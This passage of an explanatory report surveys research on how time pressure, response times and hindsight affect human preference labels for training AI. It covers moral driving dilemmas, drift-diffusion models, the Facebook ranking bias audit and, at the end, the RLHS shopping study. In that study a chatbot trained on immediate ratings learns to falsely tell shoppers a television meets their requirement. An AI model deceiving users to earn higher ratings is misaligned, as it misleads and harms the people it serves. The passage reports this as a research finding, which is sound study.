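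The model's accuracy is also an imperfect measure of consistency because Sütfeld and colleagues pooled everyone's choices. Accuracy would also fall if drivers disagreed more with one another while each stayed true to their own values. Repeating the same pairs for each driver would distinguish this disagreement from inconsistency within individual drivers.

### Six ways to ask

Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues later compared six versions of the task in *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019). Participants chose which of two people or animals to spare, either in a realistic road scene or from words and simple markers on a grey background.

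| | No time limit | About four seconds | Under two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road scene | Ordinary screen | Headset, 4.0 s | Headset, 1.2 s |
| Words and markers | Ordinary screen | Headset, 4.4 s | Headset, 1.6 s |

The first experiment, with 85 people, covered the four versions in the first two columns. The second, with 93 people, covered those in the last two. Across all versions, participants saved children about 90% of the time, elderly people about 10% and women about 60%. These differences were far larger than any between the versions.

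The apparent conflict with the 2017 paper arises because the two papers compared different time limits. The 2017 paper found less consistency at one second than at four. The later paper found no clear difference between four seconds and unlimited time, but it found a similar drop in consistency when it compared four seconds with less than two. The preferences for sparing the young over other adults, and other adults over the elderly, both weakened.

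If time pressure only made choices noisier, every preference should shrink by about the same proportion, and the estimates roughly do. On the log-odds scale, the preference for the young was 8.1 overall and fell by 3.0 under time pressure, the bias against the elderly was 6.9 and fell by 2.5, and the preference for women was 2.6 and fell by 1.0. Each drop is a little over a third of the overall figure. The similar proportions may be partly luck, because the estimates are imprecise and the drop for women was inconclusive. The tendency to stay in lane hardly changed.

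Sütfeld and colleagues give three possible causes: pressing the wrong button, misjudging someone's age or sex, and running out of time to weigh the choice. Some participants said they needed longer to tell elderly people from other adults in the realistic scenes. Such misjudgments would be a problem for a developer, because if many hurried drivers mistake the same old man for a younger one, their errors won't cancel out, and the labels will show a weaker age preference than the drivers have. A car that recognises people faster than a human wouldn't need to repeat that mistake.

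The lack of a clear difference between four seconds and unlimited time should also be interpreted with care. Without a limit, participants still gave 72% of their answers to the worded version and 82% of their answers to the road scene within the limits of the four-second versions. Most people who could have reflected at length didn't, so the experiment shows the effect of allowing more time rather than using it. Suter and Hertwig, by contrast, made their students think for three minutes. The unlimited versions also used an ordinary screen instead of a headset, so an effect of the headset could have hidden an opposite effect of time.

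### Choices at the wheel

Simulators can also show whether people do what they say they would. Pradhan, Jeong and Ross (2019) had participants drive a route that ended in an unavoidable crash, then asked them what they would choose. Their answers did not match what they had done at the wheel. In *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* (Wang, Miller and Zhang, 2025), 68.75% of participants gave the utilitarian answer in the survey, but only 43.75% made that choice while driving. The drivers may have held different values in the moment, or held the same values and failed to act on them.

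An experiment by Samuel and colleagues (2020) shows how much the second explanation can matter. As described in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, Pucci and Gagliardi's 2025 review of 29 papers, 32 drivers had two seconds to avoid a group of five pedestrians. 43% of drivers avoided the five when the alternative was to hit one pedestrian, and only 62.5% did when the alternative was to hit nobody. More than a third of the second group hit five people when they could have hit nobody, and it is hard to believe that they preferred to. Eye-tracking showed that drivers glanced left and right less at the critical moment, so some may never have noticed that they could avoid everyone. If the researchers had tested only the first situation, the drivers would have seemed to reject utilitarian values.

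Wang and colleagues tested whether drivers choose differently when they have longer to take in the scene. In their simulator, 31 students drove at about 35 miles per hour without working brakes. A bus and a truck approached in the other lane, one behind the other, and the rear vehicle pulled out to overtake when it was two seconds away. The students could see the vehicles for four, five or seven seconds in total. The utilitarian choice was to avoid the bus, because it could carry more people.

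| Time in view | Truck pulls out | Bus pulls out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 65% | 23% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| 7 seconds | 90% | 32% | 61% |

Utilitarian choices rose steadily with viewing time only when the truck pulled out. The bus then stayed in the left lane, so a driver who steered right or did nothing avoided it and counted as utilitarian. When the bus pulled out, the utilitarian choice was to steer left towards the truck. The students swerved right about twice as often as left, so some of the apparent concern for the passengers may be American drivers' habit of steering right. Everyone also met the six situations in the same order, so the effect of viewing time is hard to separate from that of practice. Wang and colleagues didn't ask the students what they would have preferred to do, so we can't tell from the percentages whether the students' preferences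 changed or they failed to act on them.

Some results are harder to attribute to noise. In *Think Fast*, Miles showed participants pictures of a car approaching pedestrians, sometimes with a seven-second limit. Participants generally preferred to avoid the pedestrians, and the time limit made them 1.23 times more likely to do so. Random errors would have weakened that preference. The limit also made them 1.32 times more likely to stay in their lane. Pucci and Gagliardi also describe a 2023 experiment by another team led by a researcher named Wang, in which 60 people had either 5 or 30 seconds to choose between their own life and a pedestrian's on a mountain road. They most often sacrificed themselves, and the shorter limit made this choice more common.

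In both experiments, time pressure strengthened a preference that most people already had. Their time limits were several times longer than the one-second limit that caused so many errors in Sütfeld and colleagues' virtual car. A very short limit may mainly add errors, while a longer one still lets people act on a quick moral reaction. But the evidence is thin, and the tasks differ in more than their time limits.

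Zhou and Zhu (2023), also in the review, found that haste can make people easier to influence. Before a virtual drive, they prompted some participants to think about caring for children. These participants were less likely than others to hit a child when they had to decide fast, but not when they had more time. If the same is true of raters, hurried labels may depend more than unhurried ones on what raters were doing just beforehand.

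The format of a dilemma can matter more than its time limit. Francis and colleagues (2016) gave people ten seconds to respond to the footbridge dilemma, either in writing or in virtual reality. Of those who read about it, 10% said they would push the stranger, while 70% of those in the virtual version did. The deadline was the same, so it can't explain the gap. One theory is that seeing the five people about to die draws attention to the outcome, although a later experiment that made their deaths more vivid didn't increase pushing. Sütfeld and colleagues found much smaller differences between words and road scenes, perhaps because their drivers had to hit someone in either lane and could only choose whom.

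### What the crashes leave out

These tasks require a choice between two victims, and most leave out braking, which real drivers would try first. They also usually make the outcome certain. In the Moral Machine, the car identifies every character correctly and everyone in its path dies, which Awad and colleagues acknowledge is technologically unrealistic. A survey described in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* found that people want the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, even if another action would have a better result. Braking resembles deferring in the earlier two-case example, so a policy can learn almost nothing about when to brake from the choices of players who know exactly who will die.

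Awad and colleagues say it is extremely hard to estimate how often real cars face such dilemmas, because drivers who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed them. Some engineers argue that a self-driving car can avoid the problem by always driving slowly enough to stop. Sütfeld and colleagues doubt this would work in city traffic, and point out that a situation too rare to worry one driver will occur regularly across millions of cars.

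Even perfectly consistent labels may be unusable. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. The age preference was one of the strongest in the Moral Machine, and the one that time pressure most clearly weakened in Sütfeld and colleagues' 2019 experiments. A developer who followed the German rules would have no use for accurate labels of this preference, whether people gave them in a hurry or not. The rules do allow a car to put humans before animals, and they leave open whether it may sacrifice a few people to save many.

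Driving in ordinary traffic requires many more moral decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked professional ethicists and members of the public to judge everyday driving scenes, presented in writing or as simulations. The driver's character affected their judgments more reliably than whether the driver broke a rule or caused a collision. The ethicists tended to agree about the scenes even when they held different moral theories. Cecchini and colleagues varied the presentation of the scenes but not the time people had to judge them. Haste seems to have little effect on the order of people's preferences in a crash, but it is unclear whether the same is true of these everyday judgments.

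## How long raters take and what their timing reveals

Comparisons between hurried and unhurried people matter for training data only if raters take their time. The worker in the opening case spent several minutes on two short replies. If real raters click after a few seconds, their labels reflect little slow judgment, so a fast policy trained on them would lose little of it.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) write in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the standard preference datasets for language models do not yet log response times. One exception is MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 pairs of model replies that includes the time spent on each annotation. The statistical methods behind InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022, do not use response times.

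### About a minute per comparison

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, logged 32 trained annotators as they made 4,200 judgments on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a widely used set of chatbot conversations with paired replies. Excluding idle pauses, the average comparison took 56 to 57 seconds and the median 47 to 48. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person reads some 230 words in 57 seconds, so reading probably took up much of the time. The annotators may have spent no longer weighing the replies than the 12 seconds that Suter and Hertwig's deliberating students needed.

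These annotators may also have been more careful than most. They later watched replays of their work and explained their choices aloud, and if they expected this, they had a reason to slow down.

| What people compared | Time per comparison |
|---|---|
| Chat replies (2026) | 56–57 seconds on average |
| Summaries of book passages (2021) | About 1.8 minutes, including a share of the reading |
| Traffic simulations with one road user (2025) | 0.7 seconds |
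| Traffic simulations with 80 road users (2025) | 42.1 seconds |

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), the source of the book figure, estimates that raters took 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. They usually read each passage once and made three comparisons. The paper also mentions sets of three comparisons that took 10 to 15 minutes, or three to five minutes per comparison, which is close to the time in the opening case.

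*Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (2025) reports that five participants ranked 500 pairs of traffic simulations. They took 0.7 seconds to rank a pair with a single road user, so those labels were snap judgments. Collecting human rankings for the whole project would have taken one person about 633 days, so the researchers built the rankings from existing demonstrations instead.

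Labels that contain more information take longer to produce. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), annotators chose between two summaries much faster than they wrote feedback on one, and they took longest to write an ideal summary. The clinicians who wrote ideal replies for OpenAI therefore probably reflected more than people who only picked the better of two replies.

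Taking more care may not make raters agree much more often. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with one another on 72% of the comparisons in the training data. The researchers, who presumably answered carefully, agreed with one another 73% of the time on a subset of comparisons. The project usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible, so nobody could tell which labels another rater would have disputed.

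Evidence from only a few projects suggests that raters typically take about a minute to read and label a pair of chat replies. That is long enough to reconsider a first impression, but shorter than the several minutes the worker takes.

### A model of choices and their timing

A rater's response time might also help a developer interpret the label. A rater who picks the warmer reply at once may prefer it more strongly than one who hesitates, but both produce the same one-bit label. Most attempts to use response times rely on the drift-diffusion model.

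In the model, a decision is a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total moves at an average rate *v*, called the drift, which is the difference in value between the two options. Random noise also pushes it up and down. The person picks the first option when the total reaches +*a* and the second when it reaches −*a*. A more cautious person has a higher threshold *a* and so waits for more evidence.

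If the noise has unit size and the first option is better, the probability of choosing it is

1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*)),

and the average decision time is

(*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*).

When *v* is zero, the average time is *a*², the longest possible for the threshold *a*. If choosing the first option counts as +1 and choosing the second as −1, the average choice is tanh(*av*), which rises from 0 towards 1 as *av* grows. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives *v*/*a*, the difference in value divided by the person's caution.

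With *a* = 1, three differences in value work out as follows.

| *v* | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time | Average choice | Choice ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.995 | 3 |

Timing helps most when preferences are very strong, as in the last two rows. People nearly always choose the same way in both, and a developer would need hundreds of answers to tell 98% from 99.8%. But the average response time falls by almost a third between the two rows.

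Without response times, the model's choice probability is the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the product *av*. Suppose one rater has a strong preference but is careless (*v* = 2, *a* = 0.5), while another has a weaker preference but is careful (*v* = 1, *a* = 1). Both choose the better option 88% of the time. The careless rater takes 0.19 time units on average and the careful one takes 0.76, so we can tell them apart by their response times.

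Raw times can also mislead. The careless rater takes 0.24 on average to answer a close call with *v* = 0.5, while a careful rater with *a* = 1 takes 0.48 on an easy question with *v* = 2. A developer who took speed as a sign of strong preference without considering who was answering would wrongly infer a stronger preference on the close call than on the easy question.

### Learning from simulated clocks

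*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the ratio of choice to time to a bandit problem, in which a system picks which questions to ask and must find the best option within a fixed time. In the paper's example, an online shop's customers skip almost every product. The skips look alike, but a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one. The method divides the average choice by the average time for each question, then fits a line through the results to estimate what the person values.

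In simulations based on each participant's estimated drift and threshold from three real datasets, adding response times consistently lowered the chance of picking the wrong option. Focusing on close calls, a standard remedy when only choices are available, did worse than asking a broader range of questions, partly because close calls use up more of the time budget.

The ratio needs an average time for each question, but RLHF usually asks each question once. A developer can train a second model to predict the average time, but its errors then spoil the estimate of value. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, propose a way to reduce this damage. Let *Y* be the choice (+1 or −1), *T* the recorded time, *t* the predicted average time, *r*₀ a rough first estimate of the difference in value, and *r* the estimate to be improved. Training minimises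 the average of

(*Y* − (*T* − *t*)*r*₀ − *rt*)².

Without the middle term, this would be the simple method of making *r* times *t* match the choice. The middle term corrects for the gap between the recorded and predicted times, so that small errors in *t* and *r*₀ nearly cancel. Their remaining effect is roughly proportional to the square of an error or the product of the two, so errors of 10% have an effect nearer 1%.

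Sawarni and colleagues report their experimental gains as curves, but their formulas can be used to calculate the savings in the simplest case, with *a* = 1 and a single unknown value. For a strong preference (*v* = 2), a learner that uses only choices needs almost seven times as many comparisons as one that also uses response times to reach the same precision in a large sample. For a weak preference (*v* = 0.5), it needs only about 18% more. These savings depend on raters behaving as the model assumes. The largest experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a real dataset of about 500,000 examples for text-to-image models, but simulated the choices and response times.

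*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of response times. The method sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put a wider gap between the two replies' scores when the rater answered faster. It never compares times between raters, and a very long pause can only move a comparison to the end of the list. With simulated raters, the method matched a standard reward model using 61% to 83% of the data. Accuracy rose least, from 76.3% to 77.7%, when the researchers generated choices and times with a drift-diffusion model. With noise-free answers, it rose from 77.7% to 82.1%.

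### Timing and hidden context

Response times could help with the earlier two-case example, in which comparisons gave deferring and gambling on act A the same score. Act A was better than deferring by 0.8 in one case and worse by 3.2 in the other, so deferring was better by 1.2 on average. Under the drift-diffusion model, very careful raters would still split evenly between the two, but those who preferred deferring would answer four times as fast, which would be evidence that the gamble can lose far more than it can gain.

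Dividing the average choice by the average time gives the wrong number when the cases are mixed. With *a* = 1, it gives deferring an advantage of about 0.29 instead of 1.2. Echenique and colleagues instead weight each choice according to its own time before averaging. They prove that only one smooth weighting gives the correct average however preferences vary, and they show how to estimate the threshold from the times themselves. The method works even if every answer comes from a different anonymous person.

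Choices alone can't do this, even in unlimited numbers. Echenique and colleagues cite a lower bound on the shortfall:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

where β is higher when choices are more consistent. At β = 4 the bound is about 2.07, so in the worst case a developer gets less than half of the best achievable average value.

The weighting can give careless raters too much influence. For very short times, the weight is roughly proportional to 1/*T*, so an answer given in a tenth of the time counts about ten times as much. A rater who clicks at random within half a second would look like someone with very strong opinions. Such clicks would cancel out over a large enough sample but could add a lot of noise to a small one. The method also assumes that all raters have the same threshold.

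Timing also would not correct a rater's hindsight. Raters who wrongly valued deferring at −2 would choose act A quickly in the first case and choose deferring more slowly in the second, and the method would accurately recover their mistaken values.

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) try to predict the choices of people whose values differ from those in the training data. Their model reads a few examples of a new person's choices and predicts the next one without retraining. They prove that a one-layer transformer given only choices can fail even with unlimited examples. Adding simulated response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from 69.4% to 87.5% on unfamiliar kinds of people, but lowered it slightly on familiar kinds, from 92.5% to 90.5%. The theory requires several people with the same values to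 answer each question so that their times can be averaged, which is rare in ordinary rating projects.

### Learning from real clocks

The results are less consistent when the times come from real people.

| Method | With simulated times | With real times |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Fewer wrong picks | Not tested directly |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Lower error | Not tested |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Same performance with 61–83% of the data | 47.2% on a reward-model test, against 52.6% for choices alone |
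| Echenique and colleagues | Error keeps falling where choices alone level off | Similarity to the target of about 0.998, against 0.993–0.994 |
| Sun and colleagues | 87.5% accuracy on unfamiliar people, against 69.4% | 70.5%, against 63.1% |

Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The score in the table is the cosine of the angle between the estimated preferences and the target. Adding response times reduced that angle from about 6.5 degrees to about 3.6. The target was an average of models fitted to each participant's choices, so the test shows that response times help recover that average from anonymous data. It doesn't independently show that the average reflects what people want.

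Sun and colleagues used food choices by 42 people, who picked one of two pairs of foods and then received a random item from that pair. The table shows the improvement with 16 example choices. With only four, accuracy on unfamiliar people rose from 58.1% to 60.5%.

ResponseRank is the only one of these methods tested on real rater times for language-model replies, and the times didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref using several possible signs of how strong a preference was, then scored the models on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

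| Sign of strength used in training | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Strength stated by the rater | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6% |

Response times were no more useful than random numbers. On a test set from MultiPref itself, the version with times beat choices alone (72.4% against 70.9%), but the version with a random order scored 72.2%, so the gain came from the training method rather than the response times. The last row shows that the method works when it has good information about preference strength. Using agreement, it matched the choices-only score with about 30% fewer pairs, though each pair needed four raters instead of one.

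He, Qi and colleagues also got disappointing results from data that included timing. They gave a language model examples of one rater's past judgments and asked it to predict new ones. Adding the rater's spoken explanations helped most, and accuracy rose by up to 9.9 percentage points over a model with no examples. Adding a log of what the rater looked at, in what order and for how long often made the predictions worse. This is weaker evidence against using response times than the MultiPref result, because the log contained much more than response times and a language model may be bad at reading such records.

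Food and money choices suit the drift-diffusion model better than chat replies do. Food and money options take only a moment to read, people choose for themselves, and one click ends the task. Chat raters read several paragraphs and judge them on someone else's behalf, often following written guidelines.

### Reading, distraction and pay

MultiPref's raters also had to state how strong their preference was, judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and justify their answers. The recorded time includes all of these steps. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the extra work hid any link between rating speed and preference strength, and that simpler rating tasks might show one.

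Even without the extra questions, a rater's time would partly reflect how much there was to read. In MultiPref, the correlation between time and text length was 0.47. The correlation between time and agreement among raters, the best available measure of preference strength, was only −0.05 overall and −0.08 within individual raters. Among texts of similar length, the within-rater correlation weakened to −0.05, apparently because longer texts tended to produce slightly less agreement.

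The drift-diffusion model treats reading as a fixed delay before evidence starts to accumulate. Sawarni and colleagues note that a constant delay is a common assumption for pictures, but that with language the delay may depend on the text. Suppose a rater reads for 45 seconds, then decides in 5 seconds when the answer is clear and 10 when it is close. If the text with the clear answer is 10% longer, it takes 4.5 more seconds to read, which nearly cancels the 5-second difference in decision time. Not knowing the delay hardly mattered in the bandit simulations, but those simulations used a constant delay for each person.

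Distraction adds time unrelated to the question. Li, Zhang and colleagues list crowdworkers' varying attention as a limitation of their approach and suggest that eye-tracking could filter out unreliable times. Removing idle pauses, as He, Qi and colleagues did, excludes time when a rater leaves the desk, but not time when a rater looks at the page while thinking about something else.

Pay can change how cautious raters are. The project behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* paid raters an hourly wage however many comparisons they finished, which gave them no direct financial reason to hurry. Raters paid by the item earn more by working faster. At 20 cents per comparison, a rater makes $12 an hour at one minute each and $24 at 30 seconds. Clients often buy labels by quantity too. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that comparing two summaries costs $0.67, based on the price Google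 Cloud then charged per 50 words, but this doesn't show what the workers earned or how the company paid them.

In the drift-diffusion model, a rater who hurries for money has a lower threshold. If *a* falls from 1 to 0.5 on a close question with *v* = 0.5, the average time drops from 0.92 to 0.24, and the chance of choosing the better option drops from 73% to 62%. The rater's values haven't changed, but any method that treats speed as a sign of conviction would score these less reliable labels as the firmest. Comparing each rater's answer times only with their own earlier ones helps if the rater's caution stays the same, but not if the rater starts carefully and speeds up towards the end of a shift.

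### A close call or a second thought

Someone may also answer slowly because they changed their mind. Suppose the worker first preferred the blunt reply to the panicking user, then thought of a more fragile reader and came to strongly prefer the warmer one. The drift-diffusion methods would infer from the delay that the two replies were nearly equal in value and train the reward model to score them almost the same. The policy would then get little training signal to choose the warmer reply. Labels that reflection had changed substantially would have little influence, while a prejudiced answer given in two seconds would be treated as a strong preference.

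Dual-process theory allows for this kind of slow answer, but the simple drift-diffusion model does not, because its drift is constant. The evidence fluctuates, but on average it favours the same option throughout the decision.

Methods for learning from response times assume that a slow answer means a hard question, whereas Greene and colleagues took slow utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas as a sign of reflection. We can't tell from a rater's log alone which explanation is right.

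How much this matters depends on how often people change their minds. Bago and De Neys's participants changed about one answer in six. If raters of chat replies change theirs about as often, most slow answers will be the same as the rater's first answer, but a developer would pay raters to reflect for the sake of the minority that differ.

Asking a rater the same question repeatedly could help tell the two apart. In the simple model, the time a person takes to answer a given question is independent of the option they choose, so they should choose each option as often when quick as when slow. If a rater saw the same pair several times and tended to choose the blunt reply when quick and the warmer one when slow, the model would be wrong for that question. This wouldn't prove that the rater had reflected, since an initial lean towards one option or a change of mood between sessions could produce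 a similar pattern. Raters might also remember their earlier answers.

Asking raters how strongly they hold a preference would be easier than inferring it from their timing. MultiPref's raters marked each preference as clear or slight, so a slow answer marked "clear" may have come from reflection, while one marked "slight" was probably a close call. But people don't always know how strongly they feel. Using the stated strengths improved the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

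## Experiments that change the conditions of rating

Researchers can't tell from a rater's log whether a slow answer came from a hard question or from the rater reconsidering. They can learn more by setting the conditions themselves. They can give raters extra time, hurry only some of them, or show them how things turned out, and then see what a model learns from the labels.

### From fifteen seconds to eight minutes

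In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Owain Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted to train a model on many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and have it predict the slow ones. Slow judgments are hard to collect in large numbers. Finding the errors in a video lecture, for example, might take five hours of fact-checking, which makes a million such verdicts impractical. Quick reactions to lectures are plentiful, and some of them agree with the slow verdict.

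Participants did two tasks. In one, they judged whether a quantity was below a given number, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the other, they judged whether a claim by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. They quickly gave each answer as a probability, then had two further periods in which they could revise it.

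| | Estimates | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Total time by each answer | 15, 75 and 255 seconds | 30, 120 and 480 seconds |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Questions answered per person | 12.9 on average, median 5 | 6.4 on average, median 5 |

Many people started at 50% and grew more confident in one direction or the other. Those who were confident from the start rarely changed much.

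The researchers then hid some of the slow answers and had several models predict them. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the person's slow answer. In the "3%" columns, the models trained on the slow answers for about 3% of the cases, plus many faster answers.

| | Estimates, all slow answers | Estimates, 3% | Claims, all slow answers | Claims, 3% |
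|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always guessing 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

With 3% of the slow answers, the regression kept about 60% of its advantage over guessing on the estimates and about 70% on the claims. The advantage on the claims was tiny to begin with, so that result is weak evidence that a developer could buy fewer slow labels. The regression did not use the wording of the question or the identity of the person answering, so it provided no basis for predicting answers to a question that nobody had answered yet.

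Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor testing ground. The slow answers were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. People could stop early, so a "slow" answer to an easy question might have taken 30 seconds. Some people may also have stuck with the number they gave at the start. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and the best two-thirds may all have been equally good, which left the models little to learn about individuals. With fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the models couldn't learn to tell from a question's wording whether people would find it hard. The researchers recommend tasks that take more investigation and allow richer answers. They also suggest questions without a factual answer, such as whether a book was worth reading, which would be closer to chat raters' judgments.

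### Choosing films in a hurry

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, hurried some people and not others, then trained a recommendation algorithm on each group's choices. The 981 American participants picked films that strangers had recommended. The 42 films had real reviews, but the researchers randomly assigned the recommenders' names, which suggested a race and a gender. So if participants favoured films recommended by people of their own race or gender, the quality of the films couldn't be the reason.

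Hurried participants had 5 minutes, read that this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, read that this was plenty, and saw a clock that counted in minutes. A second experiment repeated the test with 753 white men.

For each condition, Agan and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 70% of the participants. Its inputs included the film's rating and the race and gender of both the viewer and the recommender. Both models then ranked films for the same remaining participants.

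| Advantage of own-group recommendations | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, people's choices | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Experiment 1, model's ranking | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2, people's choices | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Experiment 2, model's ranking | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

In the first experiment, only the hurried group's preference was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish a difference between the groups. If the two estimates were about equally precise, the difference of 1.7 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.1, so chance could easily produce it. In the second experiment, neither group's preference was reliably different from zero, and the hurried group's was smaller.

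Yet all four rankings favoured the viewer's own group by a statistically significant amount. Agan and colleagues attribute this to averaging. A person's choice depends on many things missing from the model's data, and these usually outweigh a slight preference for one group. The model predicts the average choice for films with the same recorded features, so the missing factors average out and the slight preference has more effect on the ranking. Suppose a recommendation from the viewer's own group raises a film's click rate by 1 percentage point, while recorded features make click rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and everything else with one of 5 points. An own-group film would then get more clicks than an out-group film 56% of the time, but the model would rank it higher 76% of the time.

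Averaging would magnify a chance preference in the training data just as easily. Each ranking came from one model trained on one sample. In the second experiment, the rankings were more biased in the hurried condition even though the choices behind them were not more biased, so another sample might give a different result.

A short formula sets out the theory behind the experiment. The probability that someone clicks on an item is

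1 / (1 + e^(−*u*(1 − *bg*))),

where *u* is how much the person values the item, *g* is 1 if it comes from outside the person's group and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the bias, which Agan and colleagues assume is larger when people choose fast. If *u* is 1, people click on an item from their own group 73% of the time. They click on an equally valuable item from an outsider 71% of the time if *b* is 0.1, and 65% if it is 0.4.

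Here *b* acts much like the loss of consistency in the driving experiments, since it moves the click rate towards 50%, but only for outsiders' items. Collecting more clicks therefore won't remove this effect. When people don't want an item, *u* is negative, and a larger *b* makes them more likely to click on it if it comes from an outsider. The formula therefore describes prejudice only for items people want.

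*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), a trial registration that shares the paper's title, describes a plan for a larger follow-up with white men. Because the researchers didn't know how fast people must go before they choose automatically, they planned to compare a 5-minute condition with an unhurried one in 1,600 people, and a 1-minute condition with an unhurried one in another 1,600. The registration, last updated in July 2025, gives no results. It estimates that each comparison can reliably detect a difference of 2.1 percentage points, so the follow-up could miss an effect as small as the 1.7 points found in the first experiment.

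### Posts and friends on Facebook

To test whether the same thing happens outside the laboratory, Agan and colleagues examined Facebook's News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know, which ranks suggested friends. In a survey of 300 people, users reported thinking more carefully about whom to add than about which posts to react to. If Facebook trains each ranking on the corresponding behaviour, News Feed should be more biased than People You May Know.

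In the United States, 662 users shared their screens during video calls and rated how much they wanted to see each post by a friend among the first 60 items in their feed. Interviewers noted each poster's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. The researchers found no such advantage in friend suggestions, which they checked with 436 users, and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places.

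They repeated the audit with 200 people in India and compared Hindus with Muslims. Posts by friends who shared the user's religion ranked 1.11 places higher in News Feed. The advantage in friend suggestions was only about 0.2 places, but with such a small sample, the true figure could have been as high as 0.84.

For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded which posts they had recently reacted to or commented on. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9% of the last ten that users had interacted with. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty because the ranking shows people fewer posts by friends of other races, and people then skip more of the ones they see.

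The comparison between the two rankings is weaker evidence about haste than the film experiment, because the rankings differ in more than how fast people decide. For instance, friend suggestions may depend heavily on mutual friends. Users also rated posts by how much they wanted to see them but friend suggestions by how familiar the person was, so the researchers held different things constant in the two rankings. The bias in News Feed did remain when they excluded relatives. Users themselves expressed almost no preference for posts by their own group, and when the researchers asked 50 of them what the study was about, none mentioned race.

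As a remedy, Agan and colleagues suggest that a platform ask a small sample of users what they want to see. It could learn which kinds of content people click on more or less than their answers would predict, and use this to correct everyone's rankings. Like the plan of Evans and colleagues, this applies what is learned from a few considered answers to many quick ones. A platform without such answers could compare two behaviours, such as pausing over a post and writing a comment, which takes more thought. The difference between them would indicate the direction of the bias, but not how much of it remains in the comments.

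### Ratings before and after the outcome

More time does little to help a rater who lacks the relevant facts. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the two kinds of label differed in what the rater knew. For example, a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot which of three models has it. The chatbot can see the specifications, but the shopper can't. If the chatbot falsely names one, the shopper may buy it, leave happy and give the chatbot a high rating before discovering that the television lacks 8K resolution.

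Liang and colleagues used a large language model as both the shopper and the judge. In one version the judge compared conversations right after the purchase decision, and in the other it first saw a simulation of what followed. The researchers measured the shopper's actual outcome with a score called true utility, which is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that fails the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

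As training on immediate ratings continued, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. The researchers then gave 200 real people shopping tasks with prepared replies from one chatbot or the other.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
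| People's rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same, and rereading the conversation for an hour wouldn't have told them which one was lying. In the terms of the earlier analysis, the outcome supplied a part of *z* that people couldn't have inferred from *x*, however long they thought.

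The two-case example showed how hindsight can also mislead raters by making a sensible deferral look weak. In the shop, hindsight favoured caution, because a chatbot that admits none of the televisions qualifies lets the shopper leave with 0 instead of −1. The experiment doesn't show how a judge with hindsight would rate a clarifying question that turned out to be unnecessary.

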